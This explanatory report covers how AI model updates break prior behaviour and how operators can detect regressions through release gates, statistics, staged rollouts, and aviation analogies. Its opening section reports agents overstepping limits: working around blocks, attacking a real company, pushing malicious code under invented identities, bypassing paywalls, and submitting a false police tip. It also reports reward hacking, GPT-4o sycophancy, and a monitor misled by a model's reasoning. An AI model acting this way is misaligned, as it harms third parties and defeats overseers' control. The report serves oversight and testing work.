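The models kept pursuing the task after they should have stopped, but for different stated reasons. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. A fault in the test software kept it from ending the session, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. Its behaviour is less worrying than that of Mythos 5, which tried to find money to pay for a phone number and, when that failed, found another way to open the account it needed.

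A warning that restrains one version may therefore have little effect on another. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with and without extra information. The model acted against the real company in 69% of unaltered replays and in 67% of replays with a public record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but it lacked information about whether it had permission.

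Anthropic varied the strength of the evidence given to Mythos 5 that the internet was real. Moderately stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. An operator who applied this lesson to Opus 4.7, by telling it plainly that its surroundings were real, would have had little success. Stating what is forbidden seems more likely to work across models, since it also greatly reduced attacks by GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation.

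AISI's own tests also led to harmful actions on the live internet. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to push malicious code into a real software project. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so this kind of failure can happen without a misconfigured connection.

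In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data protected by a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal. According to Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the company called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

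Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* names Mythos Preview in the server case and Mythos 5 in two cases involving data that normally costs money. One of those two arose while a company researcher was using the model for work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were among the models that got around the fetching tool's limits. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

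In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the tip form with a made-up sighting and submitted it. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. The case fits the label badly because the model faced no obstacle, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. In a separate test, Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

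An operator who files all of these under "persistence" may take the wrong precautions. A rule that sends every blocked task to a person would catch a model trying to get around a paywall, but it would not have stopped the false tip. General descriptions last partly because people can fit almost any new failure into a broad enough category.

### What earlier knowledge could have predicted

Anthropic says the cybersecurity incidents were more severe than anything in its earlier reports but not a new kind of failure. It had previously seen Mythos Preview search for users' credentials without permission. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the company had also found signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview in February 2026, and discarded three days of training. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut to a reward instead of doing the task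 properly. In April, Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month to review them, and found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of those in use.

Anthropic had good reason to expect that some later model would break rules if it couldn't finish a task honestly. But it couldn't have predicted from this that a test would be connected to the internet by mistake, or that a real business would have nearly the same name as a fictional target. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

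Other evidence pointed towards improvement, which made the warnings harder to pick out before an incident than after one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives rates of destructive behaviour in Claude Code when testers had written the start of the session. These were 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview. Extending that trend to Mythos 5 would have led to the wrong prediction that reckless actions would become less frequent.

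Counting how often each pattern appeared would not have identified the dangerous one. Anthropic later sorted the biased reasoning it had flagged during Mythos 5's training. In 42.1% of the episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. Only 0.5% involved the excuse that "this isn't real", which accompanied the model's most serious incident. An operator with limited time would naturally have dealt with the common excuses first.

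The general tendency was still enough to justify precautions that don't depend on predicting details such as how the next version will justify its actions. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. An operator who knows that agents sometimes push past obstacles can restrict what they can access and test what they do when a task is impossible.

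An operator can also predict more from a tendency if she records what triggers it. Several of these cases began when the model couldn't finish its task as given. The early Opus 4.6 had lost its target, and the university's analysis tool had returned an error to Mythos Preview. In a similar case from AISI's tests, a model given a task that was accidentally unsolvable tried to break into the institute's own systems. If an operator records that a model "may break a rule when a tool returns an error," rather than that it "works around obstacles," she knows which sessions to read.

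### How long detection took

The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. By then the company had released Opus 4.6 and three successors. Anthropic did not examine this incident as deeply as the others, partly because the company's training had changed so much since that model. People could still learn about the tendency from the incident, but lessons about that particular version were of little use to anyone choosing a current one.

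A wider search covered 481 million transcripts. Automatic filters selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. Few operators could afford a search this large, but they can keep complete records of what their agents do. They need those records to look for past cases of a failure they have only just learned to recognise.

Records don't help if the monitor misclassifies what they show. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which uses Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as a simulation. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. The ways of observing failures also change from one version to the next. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports weakening in several of the properties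 that let monitors catch misbehaviour from a model's actions and visible reasoning.

Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Discovery took longer than the average Opus model stayed the newest. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, which limited the harm but also left nobody in Philadelphia with a reason to alert Anthropic.

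## Keeping old successes through training, tests and staged releases

A failure can go undiscovered for months, as the false police tip did, so it is better to prevent an update from breaking what worked, or to find the new errors before people rely on it. Developers can address new errors during training, but operators who rent a model can only test it and control how they roll it out.

### A penalty for new errors

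In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. This loss ignores the previous version, so Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. D equals L on cases the old version got right and zero on cases it got wrong. The developer chooses the weight λ on D, and a higher value protects old successes more. Suppose the new version gives the right answer a probability of 60% on each of two cases. The ordinary loss on each is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If λ is 1 and the old version got only the first case right, the loss on that case doubles to 1.02, so training puts more weight on it. The developer needs the old version's answers to the training cases, but no information about what users have learned.

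Bansal and colleagues tried a range of weights when predicting reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. With logistic regression, a developer could make the first gains in compatibility, and so avoid some new errors, with little loss of performance. The last gains lowered performance much more. They also tried two forms of D that made the new classifier imitate the old one's probabilities, and both did worse. The old classifier had learned from only 200 cases, so its probabilities were often not worth imitating.

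### Training methods for larger models

The simple penalty is much less effective for large image networks. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Amazon researchers trained the same kind of network twice on the same images. The second network had negative flips on 6.4% of test images, and the penalty lowered this only to 5.7%. On a second collection of images, the penalty raised the rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. A large network can memorise its training images, so giving some of them extra weight may teach it little about new ones.

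They had more success with focal distillation, which trains the new network to produce outputs close to the old one's:

penalty = (α + β × r) × distance between the two networks' outputs

Here r is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The best setting was α = 1 and β = 5, so closeness to the old network counted six times as much where it was right as where it was wrong. Imitation helped, unlike in the study by Bansal and colleagues, probably because the old network was as accurate as the new one.

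The table compares these methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It shows negative flips as a percentage of test images in the categories the old network knew.

| Update | Training method | Negative flips (%) | New version's overall errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same network trained again | Ordinary | 6.4 | 30.3 |
| | Simple penalty | 5.7 | 29.3 |
| | Focal distillation | 2.4 | 30.5 |
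| | Average of 16 networks | 1.7 | 26.0 |
| Categories doubled to 1,000 | Ordinary | 9.2 | 32.9 |
| | Focal distillation | 7.6 | 34.7 |
| | Margin preserving training | 6.1 | 32.8 |

Averaging the answers of 16 networks worked best in the first update, but both the old and the new version had to consist of 16 networks, so every answer required about 16 times as much computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that developers can instead average the networks' weights into a single model with equally few negative flips, though they still have to train all the networks first.

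The lower half of the table comes from *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), which studied updates that add new categories. New categories crowd the old ones, so images that were safely inside a category end up near its edge. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the score of every new category. This lets the network get the new categories right without pushing the old ones back as far, and the developer removes the bonus afterwards. To keep the new categories from becoming too weak, the network also learns from a second, ordinarily trained network. The method requires one extra training run and some tuning of the bonus. Two thirds of the negative flips remained, and the paper tested only image classifiers.

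In research at Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues adapted the idea to language models (*MUSCLE*, 2024). A company that fine-tunes an open model for one task often trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It has to train a new adapter for each new base model. Echterhoff and colleagues train the new adapter normally, then train a copy of it further on the same data. They pull the copy towards the new adapter's predictions where the copy predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old version's predictions where it doesn't.

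In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions on a test of everyday language understanding, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. If negative flips had fallen only in proportion to errors, they would have dropped to about 7.8%, so roughly three fifths of the reduction came with the higher accuracy. On the same test, the method slightly increased negative flips in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. It helped little where the new version was far better than the old one, and it doesn't cover updates that change how a model splits text into pieces, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. It can also pass on the old model's biases.

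Echterhoff and colleagues argue that even a change from one wrong answer to another can hurt users. For example, an editor who knows that a translation system always leaves out footnotes can add them herself. If a new version keeps the footnotes but puts them on the wrong pages, her routine no longer works, even though the system scores no worse.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar limit to updates that make a model more cautious. The researchers train a model to decline questions about images when it can't answer them. This training can also make the model decline questions it used to get right, so they use held-out images to set the threshold for declining and cap the share of correct answers the model may lose.

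There is no clear public evidence that a frontier developer trains its main models to agree with their predecessors' correct answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company rewards in training, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The list doesn't include agreement with the previous version, but it is open-ended. If OpenAI does use such a method, many losses still occur, since Xu and Wu found that answers to 4% to 15% of their questions got reliably worse after each update. Developers may have good reasons not to train this way, because many requests have no single right answer and they sometimes want to remove old behaviour.

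### From one failure to a release gate

Operators can refuse a new version that breaks their work, even if they don't train the model and so can't add a penalty to its training. Chishti and colleagues argue that operators must define acceptable behaviour themselves, because providers supply no specification to test against. In their framework, a "production contract" sets measurable requirements, and a regression suite groups stored cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and sends the update for review if any group falls short. For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring more than 95% of database tests to pass, every output to have the right format, and no security violations.

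The same framework could protect a company whose expense agent made up a tax number that was missing from a receipt. A clerk notices that the number in the filed claim isn't on the receipt. The team saves the receipt, the instructions, the form's error message, the model ID, the settings and a record of the agent's steps. It needs all of these because the agent may behave differently on the next run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says that to reproduce a failure, engineers have to control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run, and that current testing tools offer limited help with this.

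The team then turns the record into a stored case. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) recommends removing private details but keeping the original's gaps and errors, since a tidy, complete receipt would not test this failure. The team also needs a stand-in for the accounts form so that no test files a real claim. Song advises matching the stand-in's replies to the agent's requests instead of playing them back in a fixed order. Otherwise the agent could fail just because it looked up the employee before reading the receipt.

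The operator then writes the pass rule. The agent passes if it leaves the claim unfiled and tells a person which number is missing. It fails if it enters a number that isn't on the receipt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends making each case clear enough that two experts would give the same verdict, and keeping a correct solution to prove that the task is possible. It also advises grading the result instead of the steps, since agents often find valid methods that nobody foresaw.

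One receipt tests only one case, so the team writes variants that are missing the date, the supplier's address or another required field. It pairs each variant with a nearly identical receipt that includes the missing field. Without the complete receipts, an agent that referred every claim to a person would pass every test. Anthropic similarly had to balance its web search tests, because a model tested only on questions that require a search may learn to search for almost everything.

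Tests built only from past failures don't check whether the model still handles the tasks it has always done correctly. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves small models and stores requests they handled correctly as well as their failures. It samples these successes across the kinds of request the model is good at, and stores 30% to 100% as many as it has failures. The expense team adds 40 ordinary claims to its test suite and runs every case five times.

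| Group | Cases | Runs | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required field missing | 12 | 60 | No invented values |
| Same field present | 12 | 60 | At least 95% filed correctly |
| Ordinary claims that already work | 40 | 200 | At least 95% filed correctly |

Suppose a new version files 98% of the ordinary claims correctly, up from 96%, but invents a value in two of the 60 runs with a missing field, where the old version invented none. The new version has a higher average because it passes two more runs overall, but the gate still blocks it. Following Chishti and colleagues, the team could then change the agent's instructions or the workflow, or stay on a fallback, and test again. It could also have ordinary software reject any tax number that doesn't appear on the receipt. Song recommends enforcing such limits outside the model so that they keep working when the version changes.

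A strict gate can also keep a worse version in use. If the old version had invented values in six of the 60 runs, blocking the new one would leave the company with three times as many invented values. The team should therefore run both versions on the suite before deciding whether to block the new one.

### How many runs are enough

Chishti and colleagues left open how many runs an operator needs. Song uses three to five and counts a case as passed only if every run succeeds. This rule is demanding for an unreliable agent, because Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row (0.75³).

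Passing five runs in a row is still weak evidence of safety, because the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on that case is below 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). If none of the 60 runs with missing fields fails, and the variants are equally hard, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Even then, a company that receives 100 such receipts a month could get several invented numbers.

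Under a rule that allows no failures, the same version can also pass one day and fail the next. A version that invents a value once in 100 runs has a 55% chance of passing all 60 runs (0.99⁶⁰). If it failed, the failure would be real, but the update might not have caused it.

To compare two versions on the same cases, Song recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version passes and the other fails:

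statistic = (|gains − losses| − 1)² ÷ (gains + losses)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the new version fails eight cases the old one passed and passes two the old one failed, the result is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. The net loss of six cases could still be due to chance. Small test suites often give inconclusive results like this, so the team should read the eight new failures before it accepts the update.

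Operators can test a release gate by planting a fault. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a test that removed key safety rules from a system for handling support tickets. Compliance with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate blocked the change in both cases. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by 8 and 2 points on the two sets. With 60 tickets in each set, 2 points is about one ticket, and a gate that sensitive may often block harmless updates too.

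### How a test set ages

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed regression suite whenever the model, the prompt template, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. But operators can't start a test in response to an update they don't know about, so Anthropic, in a course on Claude Code, advises teams to run 20 to 50 real tasks on a schedule as well as after each change to their own configuration.

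Stored cases become less useful as new versions fail in other ways. A later version of the expense agent might leave the tax number blank but file the receipt under a category that doesn't require a tax number. It would then pass a test that checks only for invented numbers. Adding this as another case would catch the new failure, while a broader rule that no claim may misstate the receipt could also catch the next one. The broader rule is harder to check automatically, so the team may need both.

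Old pass rules can also reject good answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of research tasks, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after corrections to the test and with a less restrictive set-up. Opus 4.5 also failed a flight-booking task because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result. Anthropic considers this a better solution, but an airline might want the test to keep counting it as a failure.

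Song wants each repaired failure to stay in the test suite permanently unless a formal review retires it, so nobody can drop a failing case just to get a release approved. The suite then takes longer to run as it grows. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a suite that grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over more than 20 internal releases. Running each scenario five times takes 665 runs per release candidate. The system's success rate fell as the questions got harder, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean the system had got worse. To find out whether it had, a team has to run the old version on the new questions too.

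### Failures nobody thought to record

More fundamentally, a test suite can protect only what someone chose to put in it. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their prompts around failures they expected, and that there is no accepted way to measure how much of a language model's behaviour a suite covers. The length limits in Claude Code passed Anthropic's tests because none of the tests covered what the limits had damaged.

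Tests can contain the same mistake as the system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working AI agent, describes a test suite whose writers had assumed a heading format that the live system never used. All 12 tests passed while the live system produced three blocks of messages instead of four. Automatic test writing can add to the problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in software changes and had language models write tests for them. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults were written into the tests as expected behaviour, so a later repair would have been flagged as an error. A team that stores an AI system's current answers without checking them runs the same risk.

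The objection is correct about any fixed list of known failures, but operators can also store ordinary successes and complete logs. They can sample successes at random, as in *Pioneer Agent*, without having to predict how they might fail. Complete logs let people ask new questions later. Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code used 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning as well as the session files, according to InfoQ (2026). Nobody had collected this data to test for that decline.

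Teams can also turn one incident into a rule for many cases. The agent in *When Errors Become Narratives* misread a model's output because its software looked for each item on a particular line. The developers then required all such software to find items by name, and wrote a scanner to find violations. Logs and rules can't reveal a failure that appears only in new conditions, so operators also have to watch the new version in use.

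### Pinning and running two versions side by side

Pinning gives an operator time to do this before switching. But a pinned model ID keeps only one part of a version constant. Song recommends a release manifest, which lists the exact model, instructions, tools, knowledge sources and policies used together. If a new version fails, the team can restore everything on the previous version's manifest instead of guessing which part to change back. When a provider retires the pinned model, Song treats the forced move as a new release, with its own manifest and a full round of tests, even if the operator's code stays the same.

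Before retiring the old model, the operator can run both versions on the same work while people use only the old one's answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, there were 36 negative flips and 66 improvements. If each case needs a yes or a no, the versions disagree on exactly those 102 cases. A person who checks them will find all 36 new errors without reading the other 898 cases, but will miss the 34 cases that both versions got wrong.

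Running two models side by side roughly doubles the model cost for as long as it lasts, but it can be quick. A team with 50 tasks a day needs about nine days to collect the 430 paired cases that would show the 3-point fall in the earlier calculation, which is less than even the two weeks' notice Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon. Free text takes more work because two good answers seldom have the same wording, so someone has to compare their content.

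Agents are harder to run in parallel because they take actions, so two expense agents connected to the real accounts would file every claim twice. The new agent needs a simulated system, and replies recorded during the old agent's work stop being valid as soon as the new agent does something different. Simulators and graders can miss the same problems, so Song wants any improvement seen in simulation to be confirmed on a small share of real work.

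### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it tried the update on a small number of real users, who liked it. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its responses went too far in pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

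The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Results were positive in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare it with the old one. OpenAI then decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. They measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people at their expense would have looked like an improvement. Running the same test for another month might only have made OpenAI more confident. Operators should judge a release by a measure they did not use to train or adjust the system.

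OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company has not published how many received the update in those three days. A slower rollout would have reached fewer people only if someone had been looking at the right evidence while few users had the update.

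OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, unlike users who only click thumbs-down, but they may not resemble ordinary users.

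### Gradual release

In a gradual rollout, a provider applies a change to a small share of its traffic and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the provider handles a million tasks a day and an update causes a failure once in 2,000 tasks. At 1% of traffic, the failure occurs about five times a day, compared with 500 at full traffic, which is enough for the provider to investigate if it notices them. A team with 50 tasks a day learns much more slowly. If it sends 10% of its work to the new version, it needs 120 days to have a 95% chance of seeing even a failure that occurs once in 200 tasks. Small operators therefore learn more from running both versions on all their cases.

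A soak period is the minimum time a change must spend at one stage before it reaches more people. It needs to last at least as long as the failure takes to appear. A one-hour soak would have been too short to catch the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and a new readmission classifier needs 30 days before its first outcomes are complete.

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic announced both measures for any change that might make the assistant less capable. It also promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, measure the effect of each line, and have more staff use the exact version customers get. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that when users think a model has become weaker, the cause is often a change in the surrounding tools or infrastructure.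 A team that tests only new models would have missed the lower reasoning effort and the bug that erased earlier reasoning, since neither arrived with a new model.

The new tests would probably have caught the length limits, since Anthropic eventually found that problem through such tests. They would have helped less with the lower reasoning effort, because Anthropic already knew that it made the assistant slightly less capable and judged the gain in speed worth it. A gradual rollout would have helped there mainly by showing earlier that users disagreed.

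Having staff use the public version might not have exposed the bug, since Anthropic missed it even when testing that version. Better code review looks more promising for catching such bugs. Opus 4.7 found this one when Anthropic later gave it the faulty change and the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

User reports during a rollout can also take weeks to become convincing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't easily tell their reports from the usual variation until late that month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. According to Chishti and colleagues, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o's flattery became clear within days, perhaps because users could recognise it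 from a single answer, whereas an occasional weak answer is easy to put down to chance.

### Going back to the old version

Restoring the old version is often the fastest way to fix a bad release, but it can take time. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

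A rollback also loses whatever the new version did better. In a relevance-grading study, Yu and colleagues found a regression rate of 6.7% for the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and 21.8% for the move back. An operator with one serious new failure may do better sending only the affected kind of work back to the old version, if she can identify that work reliably. Sheng and Lu's results suggest that she can't rely on a general warning signal to identify it.

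Rolling back doesn't undo what the new version has already done. If the expense agent has filed 200 claims since the update, restoring the old model leaves any invented tax numbers in the accounts. The team can find them only if it recorded which version handled each claim. The team also has to keep the old version ready to run until the new one has completed a full cycle of work, including the month-end claims that tests in the first week would have missed.

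## Notices, retraining and shared incident records

Operators' own tests can't reveal failures that only other customers have encountered, and the tests don't show staff what to look for. Operators therefore also depend on the developer who made the change, the people who train their staff, and other operators who have already seen the new version fail.

### What a change notice should contain

Suppose the developer of the readmission classifier told the doctor only that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98%. This would be true, but it would encourage her to trust the classifier more on the elderly patients it now gets wrong. A more useful notice would describe how the errors had changed for each patient group. The table shows such a notice for the hypothetical update, which removed 50 errors on younger patients and introduced 20 on elderly ones.

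| Part of the notice | What the doctor would read |
| --- | --- |
| What changed | A new classifier replaced the old one on 1 March. The screen and the patient data are the same. |
| Failures fixed | In 1,000 test cases, the old version misjudged 50 younger patients and the new one none. |
| New failures | In the same cases, the new version misjudged 20 elderly patients and the old one none. |
| Not tested | Patients transferred from other hospitals. |
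| What to do | Review every elderly patient yourself. |

Providers sometimes publish some of what operators need to know about failure modes. OpenAI's notice about the image fault in two GPT-6 models named the models and the kind of work affected, so an operator could act on it. An operator could do much less with the news that a model's style and quality had changed. In a long document, operators can miss the details they need. The passage about Fable 5's hidden limits, for example, was in a 319-page document.

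The row on new failures is the hardest to fill in. Mohanty and colleagues point out that customers use models for work that developers never planned for, and that testing all of it would be impractical and costly. For example, covering 50 kinds of task in 20 languages and ten file formats would mean testing 10,000 combinations. About 60 runs of each, enough to show a failure rate below 5% if none fails, would come to 600,000 runs. None of them would include a customer's private instructions, which can change the effect of an update. A developer can still report what it tested and what it left out, so the operator can test the gaps herself.

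There is little evidence on how to write a notice that works. Mohanty and colleagues note that design guidelines recommend telling users about changes but give little advice on what to include. The hobbyists in their study had only the labels "old" and "new", and formed conflicting theories about both models. The researchers withheld the benchmark results, so the study can't show whether a fuller notice would have helped. They also raise the possibility that people would prefer a worse model if the developer presented it as an improvement, in which case a notice written by the seller could do harm.

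Microsoft's design guidance recommends matching the scale and speed of an update to what users expect, because too many new outputs at once can disorient them. The guidance is mainly about systems that adapt to their users, and it includes no measurements of this disorientation.

### How aviation grades a change

Airlines often move pilots from one variant of an aircraft to another, so aviation regulators have had to decide how much retraining a change requires. In the United States, the manufacturer lists the differences in design, systems and manoeuvres between the new variant and one that pilots already know. A board at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then judges how each difference affects what pilots must know and do, and sets one of five levels of training. The last column of the table shows what each level might look like for people who work with an AI system.

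| Level | Training for pilots | Possible equivalent for AI operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Reading a bulletin or revised manual | Reading a change notice |
| B | Guided instruction, such as slides or a computer course | Working through explained examples of new failures |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | Judging stored cases and seeing the right answer after each |
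| D | Practising manoeuvres on a more complete training device | Doing whole tasks that contain planted failures |
| E | Training in a full simulator or the aircraft, normally for a new licence rating | Qualifying again before working unsupervised |

The level of training depends on what the pilot flew before. Similarly, an AI operator who skipped two releases would need to know what changed since the version she last used, but most release notes describe changes from the previous version. The board also sets levels for checking pilots' skills and for how recently they must have practised. It can test its judgment by giving experienced pilots the proposed training and then checking them in the new variant.

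### The change that Boeing left out

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who set the training understood that the software acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off, without telling them.

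In 2017 the board set Level B training for pilots moving from the previous 737, which meant they could make the move with a short computer course. Its report did not mention MCAS. Boeing had a financial interest in avoiding simulator training. Investigators for a US House committee found that it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required such training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the board. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

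On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off in a MAX with a faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they recorded some warnings but left out the stall warning and the repeated nose-down movement. The next morning the same aircraft crashed with another crew, killing all 189 people on board.

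Boeing and the FAA then told airlines how pilots should respond to this fault. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced it and cut power to the motor that moves the tail, as instructed, but could not move the tail by hand and apparently turned the motor back on. The crash killed 157 people. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training and new software that compares readings from two sensors.

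The training system graded the differences that Boeing reported, so pilots received no training on any difference missing from its list. Operators who rely on a developer's notice face the same problem, and an AI developer may not know about a difference in the first place. The accidents also show the limits of notices and retraining. Pilots had a written procedure before the second crash, but fixing the software, which could act on one faulty sensor, would have been safer.

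### What retraining for AI operators would need

An AI equivalent would need a list of differences between the old and new versions. To make one, someone would have to run both versions on the same work, collect the negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) and sort them by type of task. Someone other than the seller should then set the level of training, because a seller may want it low, as Boeing did. A hospital could do this for its own classifier, but a small firm would probably have to rely on a trade association or an auditor.

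Practice on collected flips could save operators a lot of time. If a team handles 50 tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 200 tasks appears about every four days, so the team needs about 20 working days to see five examples. A trainer who already has five can show them in a few minutes, mixed with ordinary cases so that people don't learn to reject everything. Players in the assembly-line game learned Marvin's error boundary within one session, which is somewhat encouraging, but the objects were simple and players saw the results immediately. Neither that game nor the face recognition study tested practice before an update, so we don't know how well the skill would carry over to real work.

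Frequent releases are harder on the people who prepare the training than on the trainees. Two hours of practice after each of six updates takes a trainee 12 hours a year, but if a version lasts only 60 days, the training has to be ready within days. A sensible compromise would be to grade every update quickly and keep the higher levels for work where the flips could injure someone or cost a lot of money.

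### Learning from near misses

Even good training covers only the failures that somebody has found. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington in cloud misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The accident led to a national system, run by NASA since 1976, that lets pilots report near misses confidentially.

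Sharing helps most with rare failures, such as one that occurs once in 20,000 tasks, which a single team will probably never meet. If 100 teams each complete 3,000 tasks on a version, they will meet it about 15 times in total. But if they notice and report only one occurrence in 20, the expected number of reports is 0.75. The chance of at least one report is then 53%, and the chance of at least two, which might reveal a pattern, is 17%. With 1,000 teams, the chance of at least two rises above 99%. A small group therefore gains little from a shared record unless its members report most of what they see, while a large group can miss most occurrences and still detect the failure. The failure also has to arise in the same way for all the teams, which it may not if it depends on one company's instructions.

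Researchers who studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid in the 1980s and 1990s made near misses central to their account of "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies their findings to AI. These organisations assume that some failure modes have not yet occurred. They study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that people have stopped looking hard enough. This habit has a statistical basis, because even thousands of successes can't rule out a rare failure.

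The other traits concern how people work together. Staff with different training offer competing explanations of an odd event, and a small group always watches the system's behaviour. Teams practise improvising when something surprises them. Anyone can stop operations, and staff report near misses to the whole organisation instead of up one chain of command, in the hope of reaching someone who understands them. Dietterich cites Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, as saying that the US Navy adopted these practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

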